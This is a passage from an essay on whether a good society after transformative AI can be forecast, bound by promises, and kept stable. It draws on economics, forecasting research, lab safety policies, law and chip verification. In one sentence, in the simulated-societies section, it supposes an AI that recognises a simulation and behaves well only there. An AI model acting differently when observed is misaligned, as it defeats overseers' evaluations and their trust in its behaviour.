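The step to the conclusion is weaker still, because knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it. Popper accepted this, saying that his argument covers only developments that depend on new knowledge and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* describes this as the difference between "if you want A, do B", which people can test, and "A will happen".

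Predictions about constraints hold whatever people discover. Digital minds will need energy, and eight billion people can't each have the same beach to themselves. Many predictions about incentives hold too. For example, a company that keeps the profits from a dangerous product and never pays for the damage will probably sell too much of it.

A guarantee has to exclude bad outcomes but doesn't have to describe the future in detail, so it can use predictions based on physical constraints and incentives. Those predictions must hold whatever people discover later. Incentives are a much better guide to whether a society will be good than physical constraints are, but unlike physical constraints, they can be changed by a new invention. For example, a ruler has a reason for restraint if soldiers might refuse orders, and AI soldiers that never refuse would remove it.

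### The Lucas critique

A new policy can change people's behaviour in ways that past data don't reveal, even without an invention. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about the models that governments used in the 1970s (Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, 1976). They had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x includes what the government does, e is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then put in a new policy x and calculated the result. This assumes that θ stays the same. But people made their past decisions with the old policy in mind, and a new policy gives them reasons to decide differently. This objection is known as the *Lucas critique*.

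One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because each firm mistakes general inflation for higher demand for its own product. In this invented example, output exceeds its trend by half the difference between actual and expected inflation. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, so firms expect 2%. Output is 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below in years with none, so each extra point of inflation seems to add half a point of output. The government then raises inflation to 6% permanently, hoping to keep output 2% above trend. Once firms expect 6%, output returns to trend, because 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0.

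This model could have predicted every quarter accurately before the change. Lucas therefore argues that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate a new policy.

Pilots have the same weakness. Suppose a city of a million people tests a universal basic income by giving 1,000 residents $1,000 a month for two years. A woman with 40 years left to live might spread her $24,000 over those years, at $50 a month. She won't quit her job for that, though she might for $1,000 a month for life. Lucas mentions a similar effect in taxation, where people spend a larger fraction of their remaining income when a tax rise is explicitly temporary, because they expect it to end.

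The pilot also leaves prices and wages almost untouched. Employers will hardly notice if 50 recipients quit their jobs, but if 5% of all workers quit, wages would rise and draw some of them back. Landlords have little reason to raise rents because of 1,000 scattered tenants, but they would have more reason if every tenant had another $1,000 to spend. The full scheme would also need funding, probably from taxes that the pilot didn't include.

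The city can still learn whether the money improves recipients' health at today's prices and wages. It learns much less about a world where AI does most of the work, because whether people keep their jobs matters little when few jobs exist.

Lucas thinks economists may still be able to forecast a policy's effects by estimating how θ will change, if the government announces a rule that everyone understands and data exist on how people responded to earlier rules. Policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses, he writes, "must take the latter into their confidence". That is a good reason to base a guarantee on public, stable rules and not on officials' discretion. But the data would still be missing, because no society has lived under the rules that transformative AI might require. The critique also doesn't show how large the change in θ will be. The change may be negligible for a small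 tax reform, but it may not be when nearly everything about work and government could change at once.

### What 160 teams couldn't predict

Prediction can be hard even when the rules of a society stay the same. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict what would happen to American families. The teams used data from a study of children born in large cities around 2000. They had 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, gathered through interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine.

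The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw these outcomes for half of the families, built their models, and predicted the rest. The organisers scored each prediction on families whose outcomes nobody in the teams had seen:

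R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every family scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

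A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. Agreement between forecasters was therefore poor evidence that they were right, and combining their predictions helped very little.

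Whole societies may still be predictable even when individuals are not, because errors about individuals can cancel out. Suppose that each of a million families has a 6% chance of eviction, independently of the others. Nobody can tell which families will lose their homes, but the total will almost certainly be between 59,000 and 61,000. Insurance companies rely on this. A society can also protect people without knowing who will need protection, for example by offering housing to every evicted family.

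But errors cancel only if they are independent, and a recession can hit a million families at once. The 6% figure also describes present society, so the Lucas critique applies to it. And the difficulty of predicting individuals still matters a great deal, because a few people, such as a head of state or the head of a leading AI company, may affect the outcome so much that other people's choices don't average theirs out.

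Salganik and colleagues warn against generalising from six outcomes in one study, since predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data and the group of people. The Challenge took place in 2017, before today's language models. The similarity of the entries suggests, but doesn't prove, that a better method would not have helped much with the same data.

### Zones and stages

If forecasts are unreliable, people could try the new arrangements on a small scale. A *special zone* is a city or region with its own rules. Its prices, wages and habits can adjust together, which they can't do in an ordinary pilot. China opened Shenzhen to foreign investment in 1980 and later extended many of the same reforms to the rest of the country. A government could similarly let AI systems run most companies and public services in one city.

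The zone would still depend on the surrounding country for defence, trade and law. Most residents would have chosen to live there, and those who came to hate it could leave, which nobody could do if the whole world adopted the same system. The zone also could not test what happens when no state needs its citizens, because the surrounding state would still need its own.

*Staged deployment* avoids some of these problems by introducing AI everywhere, a little at a time, so the evidence comes from the real society. But each stage predicts the next only if the effects change gradually. If wages followed the model inspired by Korinek and Suh, a regulator who approved each stage because wages had risen in the last one would keep approving until wages collapsed. By then, companies might have dismissed the people who knew how to do the work, making it hard to go back. Stages are therefore good for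 catching faults that show up early and are easy to reverse, but gradual disempowerment may be hard to notice early and hard to reverse.

### Simulated societies

A simulation could reach the later stages without putting anyone at risk. Researchers now build artificial societies from language models. They give each model a *persona*, such as a retired farmer or a young nurse, and let the models talk, trade or vote. In principle this answers Lucas's critique, because the simulated people could change their behaviour when the rules change, as real people do.

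However, they would have to change it in the right way. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that an agent can sound like a voter or a patient while making decisions by a completely different process. Training a model on people's stories may improve how it describes their motives, but that doesn't ensure that it will act on those motives "when incentives change". A simulation of a transformed society has to show correctly how people would respond to such a change.

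The usual checks would miss this failure. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in which many researchers check only whether human judges find a model's output plausible or whether it matches overall statistics. The paper instead compares a model's output with what actual users did.

Another good check is to ask real people the same questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews several such comparisons, including one with 3,200 participants across 16 identities. The researchers in that study told language models to answer as members of each group, then measured whether the answers were closer to those of people in the group or to those of outsiders, using shared phrases, similarity of meaning and multiple-choice answers. This design can expose a model that repeats what outsiders believe about a group, which a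 judge who shares those beliefs might find convincing. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) adds evidence against the assumption that artificial populations reproduce real people's attitudes and the differences between groups.

More personas don't fix this. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a simulation framework that can draw on about a billion persona records, but language models wrote many of them, and one of its sources matches real populations only on one trait at a time. If half of a country's people are old and half live in the countryside, an artificial population could match both figures while wrongly placing every old person in the countryside and every young person in a city. The framework adjusts its samples to match chosen population figures, but its developers say that claims about causes in the real world still need outside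 validation. Nobody can provide that validation for a society that doesn't exist yet.

Decision-making in a transformed society may be easier to simulate than decision-making in the present one. If AI systems make many of the important decisions, researchers can run copies of those systems under different rules and see what they do. But researchers can't run systems that nobody has built yet, and a model that can distinguish a simulation from real use might behave well only in the simulation.

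### Could AI make much better forecasts?

All these difficulties might reflect the limits of human forecasters, and AI is quickly improving at forecasting. Researchers compare AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

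Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done since. They also worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. The AI systems may be copying market prices, since forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, calls the tournament wins "exhibition results" but still judges that AI is close to human performance.

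It seems safe to assume that AI will soon forecast ordinary events at least as well as the best people, if it doesn't already. It is less clear how much better it can get. A study of sports and films found that prediction markets had only 3% to 6% less error than simple statistical models, which might mean most of the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues in response that sports leagues try to keep their results unpredictable, and puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%.

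A guarantee about society requires answers to other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes several that AI forecasters haven't mastered. One is the conditional question, such as whether citizens will keep their influence if the government taxes AI companies. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its experts expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

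Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. For example, the countries that tax AI companies may be those where citizens already have a lot of influence, so the tax would predict influence without protecting it. An AI forecaster could try to separate causation from correlation by considering many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. Researchers plan to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This is a clever way to measure causal forecasting, but it doesn't test forecasts about a society whose rules are changing, because Freeciv's rules stay fixed during a game.

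Forecasters have done particularly badly on AI progress. They usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, which has repeatedly led them to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures. Some experts reply that even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and that these mistakes amount to one mistake because AI's various abilities tend to improve together. They may be right, but forecasters who rely on past frequencies have little to use when a society changes in a way that none has before.

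Long-range forecasts are also hard to check. In March 2026 Good Judgment noted that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were mostly the shortest-term ones (*What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*). Researchers could test long-range forecasting by training an AI only on text from before a certain date and asking it about the following decades. It would be impressive if a model trained only on text from before 1750 predicted the industrial revolution, but that would be one success, and there are very few transitions of that size to test it on.

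Popper's argument also applies to machines, because no forecaster can work out its own future discoveries without making them now. A sufficiently capable AI could perhaps predict other people's discoveries by making them first. But the society it had to predict would soon contain newer and more capable AI systems, which would make discoveries of their own.

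## Can companies and governments be bound to their promises?

A transformed society is hard to forecast partly because so much depends on what a few companies and governments decide. A binding promise would remove some of that uncertainty, because forecasters wouldn't have to predict whether a company will want to pass a limit that it can't pass.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the best policy to announce can be the wrong one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once a town stands on the plain, protecting it is better than letting it flood. People can foresee this, so they build there and the government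 pays. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*.

An AI laboratory can get into the same position. Suppose laboratory A is in the lead and promises to pause if its rival B catches up. A hopes B will then take the time to test its systems properly, because B won't have to fear that A will race ahead again. The invented numbers below show how good each result is by A's own standards.

| | A pauses | A continues |
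|---|---|---|
| **B took care** | 6 | 8 |
| **B rushed** | 1 | 3 |

Assume that B takes care only if it expects A to pause. A wants B to believe its promise to pause, since 6 points are better than 3. But when B draws level, A gains 2 points by continuing, whatever B has done. B foresees this and rushes, so A ends up with 3, even though it made the promise sincerely and its values never changed.

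With a penalty of more than 2 points for breaking the promise, A would do better by keeping it. If outsiders catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than 8. But if A loses only 1 point by rewriting the promise, it will do that and avoid the penalty. A commitment is therefore credible only if others can check it, breaking it leaves its maker worse off than keeping it, and its maker can't cancel it alone.

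But if A is bound unconditionally and B rushes anyway, the penalty makes A pause and accept 1 point instead of 3. A would do better to promise to pause only if B has taken care. B then has a stronger reason to be careful, but A needs some way to find out whether B was.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a laboratory reconsidering such a promise. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures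 fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
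- Governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

According to the policy, if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. This is the case where A pauses even though B has rushed.

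In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models, but only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it says it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies when a rival has a comparable model and its safety measures are weak or unknown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company won't stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one that is as good or better.

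A conditional promise is sensible in principle, but Anthropic judges whether its own conditions hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. It can also change the rules. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must make the change public by the day it takes effect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these revisions may be improvements, but Anthropic doesn't need the consent of the people who rely on the policy to make them.

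People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. A member of its staff, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The staff member also admits that it was easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that he should hold it to account. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't.

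The staff member is right about the text, and the critics are right that people relied on more than the text. Anthropic also had fairly good reasons, which makes the episode more worrying for anyone who wants a guarantee. It suggests that finding an honest company isn't enough to secure a promise, because an honest company can have good reasons to break it.

The pledge did have effects while it lasted. Anthropic says the pledge pushed it to build better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. These steps were feasible, but Anthropic doubts that the pledge's later steps would have been. The company now sets public goals that it calls "nonbinding" and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for instance, records that in October the company met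 a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards almost three months early.

Anthropic then slowed down without any pledge requiring it to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January, and longer if safety work hadn't progressed enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

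A company can evidently do the right thing without being forced to. But a rival or a regulator couldn't have counted on this delay in October, and can't count on the next one. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so it now has many more owners who may object if a delay proves expensive. They don't seem to have objected to this one, since the share price rose 15.9% that day. Amodei wants legislation, including a rule that would block developers from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

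### OpenAI's charter and its profit cap

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival has good values and how close it is, so it has plenty of room to keep competing, and the charter sets no penalty if it does.

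OpenAI also revised its legal structure, which had looked harder to change. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed a revised plan that October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to weigh a public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% and kept the right to appoint the corporation's board.

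The company removed its profit cap but remained under the nonprofit's control. Everyone who stood to gain from removing the cap took part in the negotiations, while only two state officials represented the public, which might have benefited from the cap. But those officials had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets, and they used it to obtain conditions, including one that lets a safety committee of the nonprofit halt a model's release. This is the clearest example so far of an AI company that couldn't rewrite a commitment entirely as it liked.

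### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024.

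The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing *model weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence in what the company itself had published. Companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and they have good reason to keep security measures secret, so some probably did better than their scores. A high score doesn't show that the promise worked either, since the company might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vaguely worded and included no way to monitor what the companies did.

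Three years later, the White House tried again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
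3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, how it is tested.

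The administration followed the accord by creating a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials in October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that this body is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump as saying that its task is to make sure America "continues to lead the World". That mandate could make it awkward for officials to tell an American company to stop.

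Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the dates listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance.

These dates are an improvement on 2023, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, and the answer is yes or no. But a company that misses a date faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, and any signatory can withdraw.

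### What binding law adds

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and protect them from theft, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

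A developer can't cancel these duties by publishing a new policy, and the Commission doesn't have to rely on what the developer chooses to reveal. It is less clear whether the penalties are large enough to deter a breach. A company with a turnover of $100 billion would pay at most $3 billion. Anthropic's market value rose by well over $100 billion on 30 November alone, so a company could easily believe that keeping its lead was worth more than the largest possible fine. Losing access to the European market would be a much heavier penalty, if the Commission were willing to impose it.

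The Act doesn't cover AI made solely for military or national security purposes, and it mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own internal research. A dangerous system might first appear in either setting. The rules also apply only to a developer's models, so a company could comply in full while its customers used those models to replace all their employees.

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the developer still decides what to promise. It can also revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause under a law like this.

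Illinois goes further by requiring audits. An auditor can find out whether a company carried out the tests it describes, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. This is valuable because outsiders otherwise have only the company's word. But confirming that a company followed its procedures doesn't show that the procedures are adequate. If they rest on a safety case, any flaw in that case also weakens the assurance the audit provides.

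Auditors can also fail in ordinary ways. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. In the previous year, Enron had paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. AI auditing lacks the agreed standards and century of practice that accounting already had by then.

Governments can also undo their own rules. President Biden's executive order on AI imposed some legal requirements, but his successor revoked it, while the voluntary commitments of 2023 were never formally undone. A new legislative majority can repeal a statute, though that is harder than revoking an executive order.

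### Could rivals check each other?

National laws do not bind foreign rivals. If American and Chinese developers are each willing to slow down provided that the other does, each needs to know whether the other has slowed down. Most proposals for verifying this start with specialised chips, because training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of them and they are much easier to track than ideas.

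The few companies that can make the most advanced AI chips could record each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners could report every resale. A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and an owner can't fake a shorter distance. In late 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could locate its chips, but customers can choose whether to install it. No worldwide register exists, and millions of chips are already in use. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

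Large data centres need so much power and cooling that satellites can find most of them. Inspectors could then visit and examine a random sample of chips, though they would miss any data centre that isn't on their list. Suppose a developer has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If researchers find a way to do the same training with only 100 chips, that chance rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

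The United States and China have no public agreement that would let either inspect the other's AI data centres. Both would worry that inspections would give away trade and military secrets. Inspectors would also have to recognise a forbidden training run, which is difficult because the same chips can train a model and serve customers on the same day.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. Every so often, a chip stores a short fingerprint of the model it is training, and the developer keeps a full record of the training run. An inspector later picks part of the record, repeats that part of the calculation and checks whether it produces the same fingerprint. A developer who trained something else would have to invent a matching record, which should be extremely hard.

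Nobody has yet used a system like this to police an agreement between rivals. Chips would need secure components that their owner can't alter, even in a laboratory with a government's resources. Most chips now in use weren't built to withstand such tampering. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* mentions a proposal to sell every training chip with a second device that monitors it, but warns that this would take time to set up and would then give people a reason to hide things.

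Even with perfect detection, the parties only learn that somebody has cheated. If the leading developers are a few months apart and inspectors come twice a year, a cheat could win the race before anyone noticed. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces, and the inspections worked well for years. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

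The political obstacles may be larger than the technical ones. Trump has said that only China would gain from a slowdown. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of copying its models through disguised queries. American companies would also struggle to make a deal among themselves, because a joint slowdown might look like an illegal cartel. Amodei argues that they would at least need an exemption from competition law.

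Some promises might still be verifiable despite these gaps. A very large training run would be hard to hide from a combination of chip records, satellites, inspectors and whistle-blowers, so two governments that wanted an agreement could start with promises about such runs. A promise about smaller-scale work, such as a promise not to improve a model's algorithms, would give inspectors very little to check.

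### Sharing the gains

Some promises concern what happens after AI succeeds. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a contract in which an AI company agrees in advance to give away a large part of its profits if they become enormous compared with the world economy. The donated profits could pay for a decent minimum standard of living when people can no longer earn one from wages.

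A company may be willing to promise a share of extremely large profits because it doesn't expect to have to pay. Suppose it promises half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. If it later earns $3 trillion in a year, it owes $1 trillion. If it thinks the chance of this is one in 1,000, signing has an expected cost of $1 billion, which it might accept to improve its reputation or recruit idealistic staff.

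The clause is tempting to break for the same reason it is cheap to sign. When the money is due, the company compares a bill of $1 trillion with the cost of avoiding it. It could move profits into a subsidiary that never signed, relocate to a friendlier country, or spend a few billion dollars persuading legislators to void the contract. Someone would have to sue it, and a government would have to be able to enforce the court's judgment against perhaps the richest organisation in history.

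OpenAI's profit cap was the closest any leading developer has come to adopting a windfall clause. It was part of the company's legal structure and lasted six years. The company removed it well before any investor could have reached the original limit, but when investors had begun to take seriously the possibility of reaching it. A single case proves little, but this one went as Kydland and Prescott would have predicted.

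A company could strengthen its promise to share profits by giving shares now to an independent fund that pays out to everyone. The fund would then own part of the profits without having to collect them. OpenAI's nonprofit now holds a stake of this kind. Taking shares back is much harder than failing to make a payment, although a company can still dilute them by issuing more. The fund would also need trustees who kept their promises.

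### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Governments might bind themselves through the AI systems they use. In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed *law-following AI*, meaning AI agents that would refuse to break important laws even if their users ordered them to. Governments would allow only such agents to do certain official work. This is one response to the danger of AI soldiers that obey every order. For example, if a president ordered these agents to arrest his opponents without a warrant, they would refuse.

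This has an advantage over most promises because the order itself fails, so nobody has to punish the ruler afterwards. It would also be easier to specify than "do no harm", since countries already have written laws, courts and centuries of decisions about how to apply them.

The weakness of relying on an AI to refuse unlawful orders is that somebody controls the AI. A ruler who could have it retrained, or quietly replaced with an obedient one, would do so before giving the unlawful order. To prevent this, outsiders would need to verify which model was running and require several independent bodies to approve any change. Governments may also put pressure on suppliers. The Indian Express reports that in February 2026 the US defence secretary gave Anthropic a few days to relax its rules against domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. The dispute was over what a supplier may restrict and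 did not necessarily involve an unlawful order, but it shows how a government can pressure a company whose limits it dislikes.

A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Stormtroopers surrounded the building and the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, so the vote was hardly free. An AI agent that treated the Act as valid would have obeyed most of what followed, but rejecting it would have meant deciding for itself who governed Germany. Designers would have to make this uncomfortable choice in advance.

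Law-following AI would still be worth having. Many abuses of power are plainly illegal when they are committed, and making them harder gives courts and voters more time to respond. But such AI protects a society only as well as its laws do, and only while someone other than the ruler guards the software.

### How long constitutions last

All these arrangements ultimately depend on a state that enforces contracts, funds inspectors and obeys its own courts. A constitution is a state's most serious promise about itself. It is public, breaking it can start a revolt, and amending it usually takes the agreement of several bodies. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and reported in 2009 that the median lifespan was only 19 years.

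If the risk of replacement were constant, a median of 19 years would imply a risk of about 3.6% a year, about a 16% chance of lasting 50 years, and about a 3% chance of lasting a century. Anyone who claims that a political guarantee would be much more likely to last needs to explain why.

The figure for how long constitutions last includes countries with frequent coups, and constitutions in rich, stable democracies tend to last longer. A new constitution also often repeats much of the old one, so a particular right may last longer than the document that first included it. But a government can ignore a constitution that remains in force, as the Soviet government did with the freedom of speech promised in its 1936 constitution, which lasted 41 years.

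The historical record of constitutions includes nothing like transformative AI. Past constitutions had to survive wars and depressions, but always in countries whose rulers needed soldiers and taxpayers. If AI ended that need, 19 years could be a far too optimistic estimate of how long a constitution lasts.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions last longer if many groups helped make them, if they are detailed, and if they are fairly easy to amend. When amendment is easy, a country can fix a bad rule without replacing the whole document. But it can also remove a promise more easily, so the constitutions most likely to last give the weakest assurance about any single promise in them.

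## Can a good society be made to last and still correct its mistakes?

A society that is good soon after AI transforms it might not stay good. The median national constitution has lasted only 19 years. AI might let people build institutions that last far longer, but the same methods would also make bad institutions last, and founders can't be sure which kind they are building.

### How risk adds up

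Divide the future into periods. Let r₁ be the chance that a society goes wrong in the first period, r₂ the chance that it goes wrong in the second if it got through the first, and so on. Its chance of getting through n periods is

S(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Over a long enough time, a constant risk of 1% per century is much worse than one that starts at 10% and halves every century, even though the constant risk is lower at first.

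| Risk in each century | After 1 century | After 100 | After 10,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 99% | 37% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 90% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 90% | 59% | 37% | 0 |

In the bottom row, the risk in century n is 10% divided by n. It never stops falling, but the society still fails in the end because the risks add up to an infinite total. As long as no single risk is 100%, a society has some chance of lasting forever if its risks have a finite sum, and no chance if they don't. Two inequalities show why:

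1 − (r₁ + … + rₙ) ≤ S(n) ≤ e^−(r₁ + … + rₙ)

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so S(n) does too. If the sum is finite, there is a date after which the remaining risks add up to less than a half. The chance of surviving everything after that date is then more than a half, by the left-hand inequality. The chance of reaching that date is also above zero, because only finitely many periods come before it. In the halving example the risks add up to 0.2, so the chance of lasting forever is between 0.80 and 0.82.

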